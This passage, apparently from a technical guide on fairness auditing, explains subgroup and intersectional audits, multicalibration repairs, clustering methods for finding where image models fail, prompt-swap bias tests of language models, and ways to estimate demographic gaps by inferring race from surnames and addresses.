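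In the example, a rule that predicts a flag for blue men and nobody else is right about three of the four combinations of sex and colour, or 75% of people. A rule that uses only sex or only colour is right 50% of the time. When a system flags half of everyone, a rule that predicts a flag for everyone in a group with an above-average flag rate, and for nobody else, is right 50% of the time plus twice the group's unfairness. For blue men, this is 50% + 2 × 12.5% = 75%.

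Kearns and colleagues prove that this kind of audit is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm must find a rule that does slightly better than guessing whenever the family contains one that does clearly better, whatever process produced the labels. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can do this on every dataset, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. This is a worst-case result, though, and common methods such as regression often find good rules in real data.

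GerryFair, the program that Kearns and colleagues released, uses linear regression to search for groups with high error rates. It gives each protected attribute a weight, and the people whose weighted total passes a cut-off form a group. Anyone can confirm a group it finds by counting the errors in that group. The search can miss groups, so one with a high error rate may still exist even if the program finds none.

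The program can also train a fairer model. In each round, the auditor finds the worst group, and the learner retrains with a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each decision. Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 American communities. The model predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, and the protected attributes mostly described race. Unfairness in false positives fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. An unfairness of 0.026 equals a gap of 26 percentage points for a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data. Removing all the unfairness the auditor could detect raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for a model that always predicts low crime.

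To test whether the regression was missing any unfairness, the researchers repeated the training with only two protected attributes and checked 400 groups directly. The largest unfairness fell from 0.028 to under 0.0028, so the regression had not missed much in that case. Such a direct check is impractical with 18 attributes. On census data about incomes, the training had still not converged after about 180,000 rounds. All these figures come from the training data, and results on new people could be worse.

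### Exact search with a solver

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) replaces the regression with a solver for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a variable is 1 if the group's description includes a certain attribute value and 0 if not. The solver discards large batches of descriptions once it has proved that none of them beats the best one found so far. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no group in the family has higher unfairness in that dataset than the one it found.

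They also prove a link to the maximum subgroup discrepancy, the largest difference between any group's shares of two populations. Here the two populations are the people the system flags and the people it does not:

discrepancy(g) = unfairness(g) / (share flagged × share not flagged)

Blue men are half of the flagged people and none of the unflagged people, so their discrepancy is 0.5, which equals 0.125 / (0.5 × 0.5). The denominator is the same for every group, so the same group is worst by both measures.

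Němeček and colleagues tested the search on census records from California, using 50,000 people at a time and families of up to 56 million combinations. They audited the recorded outcomes, treating them as a perfect model's predictions. The solver found the most unfair combination and proved that no other was worse. For GerryFair's weighted groups, it could not finish the proof within 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), but the groups it found showed notably more unfairness than those GerryFair found. GerryFair can therefore report a clean result when there is unfairness. The comparison slightly favors the solver, because it could start from GerryFair's answer.

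For an exact search, the auditor must first divide attributes such as age into ranges, and the running time can grow exponentially. Training a model this way is harder. Němeček and colleagues gave the solver four hours to train each linear model on 10,000 people, and they expect the method to suit small models better than neural networks. They made the training manageable by adding a constraint only when a proposed model was unfair to some group, so the solver never needed more than 47 constraints. The proof of fairness covers only the people in the dataset, so it doesn't guarantee that the model stays within the limit on new data, where unfairness was mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. An auditor who only wants to find the worst-affected group can skip the training and run the search on the decisions of a system of any size.

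### Scores that are right for every group

When a system produces risk scores, the auditor can ask whether the scores are right for every group in the family. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define two versions of this requirement:

- **Multiaccuracy:** in every group, the average score is within a tolerance α of the average true risk.
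- **Multicalibration:** in every group, this also holds among people with about the same score, apart from a small share of the group.

Suppose every member of a group has a risk of 50%, and a system gives half of them a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. The average score equals the average risk, so the system is multiaccurate for this group, but it is not multicalibrated, because the people who score 1 have the outcome only half the time.

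Both requirements depend on which groups are in the family. Suppose blue men and green women have a risk of 60%, blue women and green men have a risk of 20%, all four groups are the same size, and everyone gets a score of 40%. The scores are perfectly calibrated for men, women, blue people and green people, yet they are wrong by 20 percentage points for every person.

### The repair loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a method for making scores multicalibrated:

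1. Divide the scores into narrow ranges.
2. Look for a group and a score range that together contain enough people and whose average score differs from the outcome rate by more than α.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group and range remain.

Suppose a system gives 400 people a score of 0.30, and the family contains two groups, women and people over 60. Each row below represents 100 people.

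| | Outcome rate | Start | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 60 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Other women | 30% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Men over 60 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Other men | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Women have an outcome rate of 40%, so the first repair raises their scores to 0.40. This makes the scores of younger women less accurate. The people over 60 who now score 0.40 are all women, and their rate is 50%, so the second repair raises their scores to 0.50. The women who still score 0.40 have a rate of 30%, so the third repair moves their scores back down.

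The loop corrected the scores of women over 60 even though that combination was not in the family. It does not always correct such combinations. In the example where everyone scores 0.4, the loop would make no corrections if the family consisted of men, women, blue people and green people.

The loop must stop because every repair brings the scores closer to the true risks. If n people's scores are too low or too high by δ on average, shifting them by δ to correct this reduces the sum of squared errors by nδ². The first repair reduces it by 200 × 0.1² = 2, and the other two by 1 each, which takes the total from 4 to 0. If each repair shifts the scores of at least 1% of the population by at least 0.05, there can be at most 1 / (0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 repairs. For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, if at all, when the auditor has enough data.

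Real data is limited, and each repair depends on the results of earlier ones, so the loop can start fitting noise. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how many examples the theory requires. Under this formula, halving both the tolerance and the width of the score ranges multiplies that number by about 45. The developer must also save the repairs in order and apply them in the same order to each new person, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out.

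When a family has too many groups to list, step 2 becomes the same kind of learning problem as a subgroup fairness audit and is just as hard in the worst case. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) uses a learning algorithm for this step in a similar loop. The method needs only a system's predictions and a fairly small set of labelled examples, so an outsider can run it without seeing how the system works.

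### Does the repair help in practice?

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration methods more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and language data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the methods did not improve calibration for the worst group. These networks were already close to multicalibrated after ordinary training, and any data held out for the methods could not be used for training. The methods helped more with large image and language models and with models that started out poorly calibrated, but the results depended heavily on the methods' settings. Sometimes a standard correction that fits one curve to everyone's scores did nearly as well.

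The loop also has to sort scores into ranges again after each repair, which *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes as part of why useful versions are hard to build. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a version from Meta that avoids fixed ranges. The user names attributes rather than groups, and a set of decision trees learns to correct the scores, using the current score as one of its inputs. The program repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling. If the first round makes that error worse, it keeps the original scores.

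Meta uses the method on hundreds of models. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling, a standard single-curve correction, on 24 of 27 models. This is consistent with Hansen and colleagues' finding that repairs work best with a lot of data. However, Meta's live results cover only overall performance, so they do not show how much any disadvantaged group gained.

### Harm that a passing result can hide

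Subgroup fairness multiplies a gap by the group's size, so it permits severe harm to a small group. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the UK police face search, Black women had a false positive rate of 9.9% at a threshold of 0.80, compared with an average of 3.1% across the six groups. If each group accounted for a sixth of searches, the unfairness towards Black women would be about 0.011, just above a limit of 0.01. If Black women accounted for 1% of searches, as they do of arrests, it would be below 0.001 and pass, although each woman would face the same risk of a false match.

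Multicalibration, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define it, applies the same tolerance to every group above a minimum size and gives no guarantee for smaller ones. With either method, an auditor should also report the ordinary gap in error rates, with its confidence interval, for any small group there is reason to worry about.

An auditor cannot check every conceivable group. Any system that makes mistakes is completely unfair to the group of people it got wrong, as both Kearns and colleagues and Hansen and colleagues point out, but nobody could have identified that group in advance. The auditor therefore has to choose a family of groups that known attributes can describe. If the data has no column for disability, even a proof about 56 million combinations provides no direct evidence about disabled people.

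Wrong labels also cause problems, because the repair loop treats recorded outcomes as the truth. If a hospital records untested patients as healthy, the loop will lower the scores of groups that doctors test less often. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not correct unfair data.

Scores that are calibrated for every group can still produce very different error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecast that gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of those days in A and two in B, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But anyone who takes an umbrella when the chance is above 50% will carry it needlessly on both of A's dry days and on none of B's eight. The researchers argue that such differences don't necessarily indicate discrimination, since nothing known beforehand distinguished the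 dry days from the wet ones.

An operator who wants similar error rates despite the conflict with calibration needs a further step. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) presents a method that leaves the scores unchanged and adjusts the thresholds for overlapping groups. On census data from Pennsylvania, with groups defined by sex and by race, the method quickly came close to meeting its fairness targets, even though the scores it started from were not guaranteed to be multicalibrated.

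## Finding harmed groups in image and language systems

A slice search works on columns such as age and clinic, but photographs and texts don't come with them. A hospital may record the age and sex of the patient in a chest X-ray, yet it rarely records whether the X-ray shows a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs often learn to detect the drain, so they miss patients who have not been treated yet. A search of the hospital's table cannot find that group, because no column records the drain.

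Auditors of image systems usually turn each image into a list of numbers, group images that have similar numbers and similar errors, describe each group in words, and then check each description on new images.

### Clustering images by content and error

The list of numbers, called an embedding, comes from a neural network that gives similar images similar numbers. CLIP, a widely used network trained on captioned pictures from the web, produces embeddings for both images and phrases, so a photo of a dog in snow gets numbers close to those for the phrase "a dog in snow".

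Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built a method on such embeddings that later researchers still use as a yardstick. Domino sorts the images into a fixed number of clusters and adjusts the clusters to maximise

Σᵢ ln Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

where Sⱼ is a cluster, zᵢ is an image's embedding, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the system's prediction. The number γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the content of the image.

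Suppose the system called a patient with a collapsed lung healthy, and the patient's X-ray could belong to either of two equally large clusters. The X-ray's embedding fits cluster A four times as well as cluster B. In A, half the patients are ill, and the system calls half of all the patients healthy. In B, 90% are ill, and the system calls 90% of all the patients healthy, so most of B is missed cases. The X-ray has a 20% chance of belonging to B when γ is 0, 45% when γ is 1, 72% when γ is 2 and almost 100% when γ is 10. A high γ groups the errors together, but the images in a cluster may then have little else in common.

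To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of its most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase for a cluster of collapsed lungs that the model missed might just be "collapsed lung".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which group the model failed. They had made the group rare in the training data, mislabeled it, or tied the outcome to another feature of the image. The settings covered everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

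Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the groups, even though these failures were planted to test it. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. They also ask whether embeddings learned from web data make some under-represented groups harder to find, which would be a serious fault in a fairness audit.

### Later methods

Several later methods change the data used for clustering. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) added radiologists' reports and scanner records to the X-ray embeddings. They measured precision at 10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the planted group. When the planted group was X-rays taken from the side, precision rose from 0.62 with images alone to 0.74 with all three sources. Scanner records alone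 reached 0.91, but those records state the angle of the X-ray, so they directly identify the planted group. Wrong labels were the hardest case, and clustering on images alone scored 0.67, the same as looking at all the misclassified images.

*LADDER* (2024) translates the audited model's internal features into CLIP-style embeddings, which raised precision on medical images by about 50% over *Domino* and similar methods. *Domino* and most of its successors look for errors on whole images. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang et al. (2025) extend the search to systems that locate individual objects. They criticise the older methods because a region of embedding space may not match any concept a person would recognise.

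The description step has changed too. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model that handles both images and text describes each cluster in five words from a collage, so nobody has to write a list of phrases in advance. But a fluent description can still be wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) shows a group of women's faces that a model had misclassified. Domino described the group as "man", and another tool described it as "native".

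CB-SLICE needs no outside descriptions because it uses a model that first predicts concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the class from them. It clusters the errors by concept and reports the concepts that define each cluster. On a set of celebrity faces, its precision at 10 was 0.92, compared with 0.63 for Domino on the same model. Someone must label the concepts and train a model of this type, so an auditor who has only a finished system's predictions cannot use CB-SLICE directly.

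### Why a convincing description can be wrong

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can use these clusters to identify where a model does badly. The researchers showed 15 computer science students clusters of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some clusters came from Domino, some came from a rival method called PlaneSpot, and some were errors picked at random. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on them than on that object overall.

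The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown from a cluster were no more likely to be correct than others; 60% were correct, about the same as the overall rate for the two tools.

This happens because the tools disproportionately select examples the model got wrong. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 30% of photographs, whether or not the broccoli is on a pizza. A tool might still collect 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza, including 16 in which the model missed it. These photographs share a theme, but the model is no worse at detecting broccoli on pizza than broccoli elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to gather photographs that fit the description without regard to whether the model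 got them right.

Three students saw each cluster, and for 75% of the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters they did not all describe the same group. It therefore makes sense to ask several people what a cluster has in common and test each answer. The study involved everyday objects, and the question may well be harder to answer for a cluster of patients.

### Clusters and patient groups

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested whether clusters expose larger gaps than the usual comparisons by sex or age. They trained one model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another to detect malignant skin lesions. For each model, they formed 15 clusters on one set of images, using a version of Domino that does not need true labels, and measured accuracy on a separate test set. The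 test sets contained 22,281 X-rays and 68,496 skin images.

Researchers first tested the clustering method on X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks. An audit that used information about only one mark missed the larger gap caused by the other, while the clusters revealed it. On the unaltered X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some clusters, although it was around 90% in most. None of the groups defined by the 20 recorded attributes, which included sex, age and other illnesses, had accuracy that low.

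The gap on skin images looks even larger. The model was only 5% accurate on one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. That is about 700 errors, and at least 680 must have been false alarms, because there were only 17 cancers to miss. The method groups images partly by the model's predictions, which were weighted heavily here. When a disease is rare, almost any cluster of flagged images will have low accuracy, for the same reason that positive predictive value falls with the base rate. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the method forms clusters, so it isn't good evidence that the model serves some type of patient badly.

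The clusters also did not match demographic groups. On X-rays, they corresponded poorly to sex, age and ethnicity, and on skin images they followed the colour and size of the lesion. This method can't replace comparing demographic groups, but the clusters can help explain a gap that an auditor has already found that way.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) did this for a sex difference in how well a model detected collapsed lungs, which persisted even when the training data had equal numbers of men and women. The clusters where the model performed best and worst differed in how many patients had chest drains, and the model predicted a collapsed lung with more confidence when a drain was present. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one dataset, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. Suppose a model wrongly flags 40% of such patients with a drain and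 10% of those without, regardless of sex. Its false positive rate would still be higher for men, at 16.9% compared with 14.4% for women.

When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that equal shares of men and women had drains, the difference in performance was no longer significant. Other illnesses also varied between the clusters and may explain some of the difference. An auditor who finds a cluster with many errors should count the men, women, older people and members of other groups in it, because a fault whose cause is unrelated to sex can still affect mostly one sex.

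### Crossing demographics with image conditions

If an auditor already suspects certain conditions, such as poor light, it may be simpler to measure them and build a table. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, did this for models that label faces as male or female. They calculated the brightness and sharpness of each photograph in two datasets, sorted each measure into low, medium and high, and combined these levels with race and age. For a third dataset, of celebrities, they used existing labels such as eyeglasses and blur.

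The largest gap was on the UTKFace dataset. One model classified 92.3% of faces correctly overall and 86.6% in bright light, the worst single condition, but only 65.9% in the worst combination of demographics and conditions. On the other two datasets, accuracy in the worst combination was 21 and 8 percentage points below the same model's overall accuracy.

Those worst groups seem to be very small. An accuracy of 65.91% is consistent with 29 correct answers out of 44. If the group's true accuracy were 92.3%, a result that low would happen by chance about once in two million tries, so the problem is very probably real. But Aslam and colleagues do not report confirming the gap on separate images, and they trained with only one random seed.

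They then tried six repairs and repeated the audit after each. These are the results for the same type of model on UTKFace:

| | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92.3% | 65.9% | 26.4 points |
| More weight on rare groups in training | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 points |
| More weight on whichever groups have the highest loss | 89.4% | 72.7% | 16.7 points |

The last repair has the smallest gap but not the most accurate worst group, because it narrows the gap partly by lowering overall accuracy. No repair was best everywhere. Training on artificially blurred and darkened copies of images raised the worst group's accuracy from 71.4% to 77.4% for one model and dataset, but lowered it from 74.2% to 71.4% for the same type of model on another dataset.

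The audit also reports whichever group does worst each time, which may not be the same group. An accuracy of 74.19% fits 23 correct out of 31 and cannot come from a group of 44. The people who did worst before the repair may have gained more or less than the table suggests. A second audit should report results for both the original worst group and the new one.

### A group with few errors that is still at risk

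All these methods look for errors, so they miss groups on which a model is right for the wrong reason. Mansouri (2026) tried to find such groups in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, using a standard test set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. These groups are types of picture, not people, but a chest X-ray model that relies on chest drains has the same problem.

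The audit estimates the share of the model's evidence about the bird that the background could not also supply. If the bird evidence and background evidence have a correlation of ρ, this share is 1 − ρ². It was 24.8% for waterbirds on water, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, and 59.0% for landbirds on land.

After some pilot runs, Mansouri fixed a rule for choosing a group. Among the groups on which the model does well, it selects the one with the smallest remaining share. Mansouri then trained five new models, applied the rule to each, and froze the choices before looking at separate test images. The rule selected waterbirds on water every time. Moving these birds to a different picture of water left the accuracy at 93.2%, while moving them to land cut it to 40.6%. The first result shows that cutting and pasting the birds did not itself cause the drop.

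This is a good example of discovery and confirmation on separate data, but it is weaker evidence for the new measure. Only two of the four groups qualified, and choosing the one with lower accuracy would have given the same answer. In another experiment, a search without group labels found images on which the model was 98.8% accurate despite little remaining evidence. A search that used a random direction in place of the background did about as well, and Mansouri did not test whether changing the background would harm the model's performance on those images.

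### Changing the person in a prompt

A language model's input seldom identifies who wrote it, so auditors often add an identity to the prompt. They describe a person, ask the model to rate or advise that person, then change a word such as "man" to "woman" and compare the answers. Since nothing else in the prompt changes, the word must have caused any consistent difference. This method shows how a model responds to labels, but it can't show how many real people the responses affect.

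Many of these audits look for intersectional bias. A common test reports a bias against a combination of identities if the model's answers for that combination are further from the average than its answers for either identity alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this test goes wrong. Suppose a model attributes 3 more points of anxiety to women than to men, and 4 more points of depression to Muslims than to Hindus. Even if the model doesn't treat Muslim women specially, the two effects together put them √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from Hindu men. That is further than either effect alone, so the test wrongly reports a bias specific to Muslim women.

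The test can also miss a real one. If a model adds 3 points of anxiety for being a woman and removes 3 for being Muslim, the two effects cancel. If it also adds 2 points for Muslim women in particular, the net difference is only 2 points, and the test would not detect it.

The replacement, Addis, predicts each answer by adding the separate effects of the person's attributes. It then measures how far the average answers for a combination of attributes lie from that prediction. To estimate how large a distance chance could produce, it keeps the predictions, randomly flips the sign of each person's difference from them, and repeats the calculation 2,000 times. This preserves the separate effects but removes any interaction between them. The common test instead shuffles the identity labels, which removes both, so it tests whether identity has any effect at all.

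Rahul and colleagues compared the tests on 150 synthetic datasets that had separate effects but no interactions, with 738 pairs of identities in each. The common test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, and Addis wrongly flagged 0.09. When they added interactions to the data, Addis found 84% of them. Giving the common measure the same sign-flipping check stopped its false alarms, but it found only 32% of the interactions.

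Addis is less reliable on real questionnaires, where answers are whole numbers. Rounding can create small interactions, for instance because an answer at the top of the scale can't go any higher. With rounded answers, Addis flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets that had no planted interactions. The target was 5%.

They then generated 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity, and asked 13 open models to rate each person on 82 questionnaire items. The common test flagged an average of 52 of the 738 pairs per model (7.1%), fewer than it flagged in the synthetic data with no interactions. Addis flagged an average of 22 (3.0%). Only about nine pairs were on both lists, so Addis also found pairs that the common test had missed.

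Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation stood out in every model. About half of all flagged pairs reappeared with a fresh sample of people, but the three main pairs of this type nearly always did. The direction of their effects was less stable. Models rated queer transgender people as less anxious than would be expected from the two labels separately, by about 0.28 points on a 21-point scale, but in most models this difference shrank or disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts.

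Some pairs were too rare to test this way, including 47 combinations of caste and class. For these, an auditor can write four versions of the same description. If a model gives a rich Brahmin 10 points, a rich Dalit 12, a poor Brahmin 13 and a poor Dalit 18 (invented figures), the interaction is 18 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 3. With this method, the researchers found a clear interaction between caste and class, which the main audit had missed, in 12 of the 13 models.

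### When separate biases add up

Addis leaves out harm that comes from separate biases added together, and Rahul and colleagues state that it does not measure harm. They exclude such cases by definition. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", so they look only for what exceeds the sum. But people experience the whole disadvantage, whether or not it exceeds that sum.

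Suppose a model scores job applicants, and employers interview everyone with at least 70 points. The model takes 3 points from women and 4 from Muslims, with no interaction, so Muslim women lose 7. Of four equally qualified applicants, the Hindu man gets 75, the Hindu woman 72, the Muslim man 71 and the Muslim woman 68, so only the Muslim woman misses out on an interview. Addis would flag nothing in the scores, but it might flag something in the interview decisions, because effects that add up on one scale may not add up on another. An interaction can also work in a group's favour, as perhaps happened with the lower anxiety ratings for queer transgender people.

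An audit should therefore rank groups by their total disadvantage in the decisions that affect them, and test for interactions to choose a repair. If the model stops penalising women and stops penalising Muslims, the Muslim woman's score returns to 75. If it had also taken 2 points from Muslim women in particular, her score would still be 73 after both repairs, and someone would have to examine that combination to find out why.

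## Finding harmed groups without demographic data

To compare error rates by ethnicity, religion or health, an auditor must know who belongs to each group, but many organisations don't hold that information. Sometimes the law restricts collecting or using it. American lenders must not discriminate by race, yet they generally may not ask applicants their race unless the loan is a mortgage. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age or gender. Other organisations have never asked, or have asked and received few answers.

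The auditor can then try to collect demographic data lawfully, infer it from other information, link the system's records to aggregate statistics, or cluster people without it.

### Asking people directly

About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). People who answer may differ from people who don't. If a system wrongly rejects 20% of group B, and those people are half as likely as the rest of the group to answer the survey, the error rate among those who answer will be only about 11%.

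LinkedIn tried to correct for this by modelling how likely each kind of member was to respond. The corrected estimates were in the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate accurately, and every new system would have needed its own correction. A smaller survey of randomly chosen people is usually better, as long as most of them answer.

### Inferring race from surname and address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures for surnames and for areas. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

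P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′), summed over all groups r′

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of that group's whole population that lives in area g.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. A neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of B and 1 in every 10,000 members of A. For someone with that surname who lives there, multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A. The probability of B is therefore 1.2 / 1.8 = 67%, although the surname alone made A more likely. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), someone called Diaz in ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being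 white.

The formula assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Relatives who share a name often live near each other, so this isn't quite true. The census figures also have gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

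In 2013 the American consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, and the case ended in a $98 million fine. Some studies suggested that the method exaggerates racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) worked out when it does.

### How errors in the inferred group distort a gap

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. Thresholding assigns each person to the group whose probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%, and drops anyone who has no group above it. Weighting counts each person in every group according to their probability of belonging to it, so the person in the example would count as 0.67 of a member of B and 0.33 of a member of A.

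Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 people each, with 70% of the first in group A and 70% of the second in group B. The auditor knows only where each person lives. Thresholding assigns everyone in the first neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the second to group B. The table shows the measured gap in loan approval rates under three lending policies. The first policy is an example from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

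| Who gets a loan | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the first neighbourhood, nobody in the second | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| First neighbourhood: 90% of A, 60% of B; second: 50% of A, 20% of B | 46 points | 52 points | 21 points |
| Both neighbourhoods: 80% of A, 40% of B | 40 points | 16 points | 6 points |

Under the first policy, thresholding counts 30 approved members of B as A and 30 rejected members of A as B, which widens the estimated gap. Weighting estimates the gap correctly because neighbours receive the same treatment whatever their group. Under the third policy, each neighbourhood mixes people whom the lender treats differently, so both methods miss most of the gap. Weighting can also exaggerate a gap if the lender favours B within each neighbourhood but approves fewer people where most of B live.

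Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications that included self-reported race. They inferred race from address alone. As in the second row, thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 tended to increase the overstatement, and it raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. Meta's system for reducing bias in ad delivery uses a 50% cut-off. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that Meta may underestimate disparities if it ignores the system's inference errors.

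Inferring race from names and addresses can exaggerate one group's gap and shrink another's. Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records state their race, with average car-insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Based on self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters, and $3.55 higher for Hispanic voters. When race was inferred from first name, surname and address, the gap was $3.42 for Black voters and $3.32 for Hispanic voters.

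About 22% of the people whom the method labelled Black had described themselves as white. Mixing the groups would have reduced the Black–white gap to $1.71 if the errors had been unrelated to premiums within each group. But the errors depend on where people live, because Black people in mostly white areas are more likely to be labelled white. If premiums are lower there, the people left in the "Black" group will have higher premiums than Black voters as a whole.

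### Correcting the estimate or giving a range

McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, reduce the error by comparing people in the same area who have different surnames. Suppose one neighbourhood has equal numbers of people with two surnames. With the first surname, 80% belong to B and the lender approves 30%. With the second, 20% belong to B and the lender approves 60%. If surname is related to approval only through race, the approval rates a and b of the two groups must satisfy

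0.2a + 0.8b = 30% and 0.8a + 0.2b = 60%

The solution is a = 70% and b = 20%, a gap of 50 points. Weighting would give a gap of only 18 points. In a test on North Carolina voters, a full statistical model built on this idea reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption fails if a lender reacts to the name itself, or if people of the same race but with different surnames tend to have different incomes.

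Another option is to report a range. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), which studied the American tax authority. The authority does not record race, so they inferred it. Using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, they estimated that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range depends on assumptions about how errors in inferred race relate to audits. They supported these assumptions by matching some taxpayers to records of self-identified race. A method with weaker assumptions could not establish which group the authority audited more often.

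These methods are for measuring groups. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) argues that a model's estimates of gender can give a valid figure for a group even though it may be illegitimate to use the model to label a particular person.

LinkedIn's system gives each person a probability for each race instead of assigning a single one. One team holds the probabilities and another holds the results of the AI system under test. The first team calculates weighted totals from the second team's encrypted results without being able to read them, and the second team decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn also randomly changes some of the self-reported survey answers beforehand, so nobody can be sure a particular answer is real. This protects the survey answers more than the inferred probabilities. As the evaluation of Meta's system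 points out, BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate the probabilities.

### Linking records to aggregate statistics

A national statistics office may know where everyone was born and be able to provide counts without identifying anyone. Suppose a rule flags all 1,000 vocational students who live near their parents and none of the 1,000 university students who live far from theirs. The office reports that 400 of the vocational students and 100 of the university students have a migration background. The rule therefore flags 400 of the 500 students with a migration background (80%) and 600 of the 1,500 without one (40%).

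This answer is exact because the rule uses only the attributes in the office's table. If staff then choose which flagged students to visit, the office cannot tell from the same counts whether staff favour one background over another. It would also have to link the visits to its records.

### Hierarchical bias-aware clustering

When no demographic data is available at all, an auditor can group people by their other attributes and check whether the system treats one of the groups differently. The auditor first chooses a metric for each person, for example 1 if the system flags them and 0 if it does not, and sets part of the data aside. Hierarchical bias-aware clustering then works as follows on the rest:

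1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one in which the metric has the highest standard deviation.
3. Divide it into two clusters of people with similar attributes.
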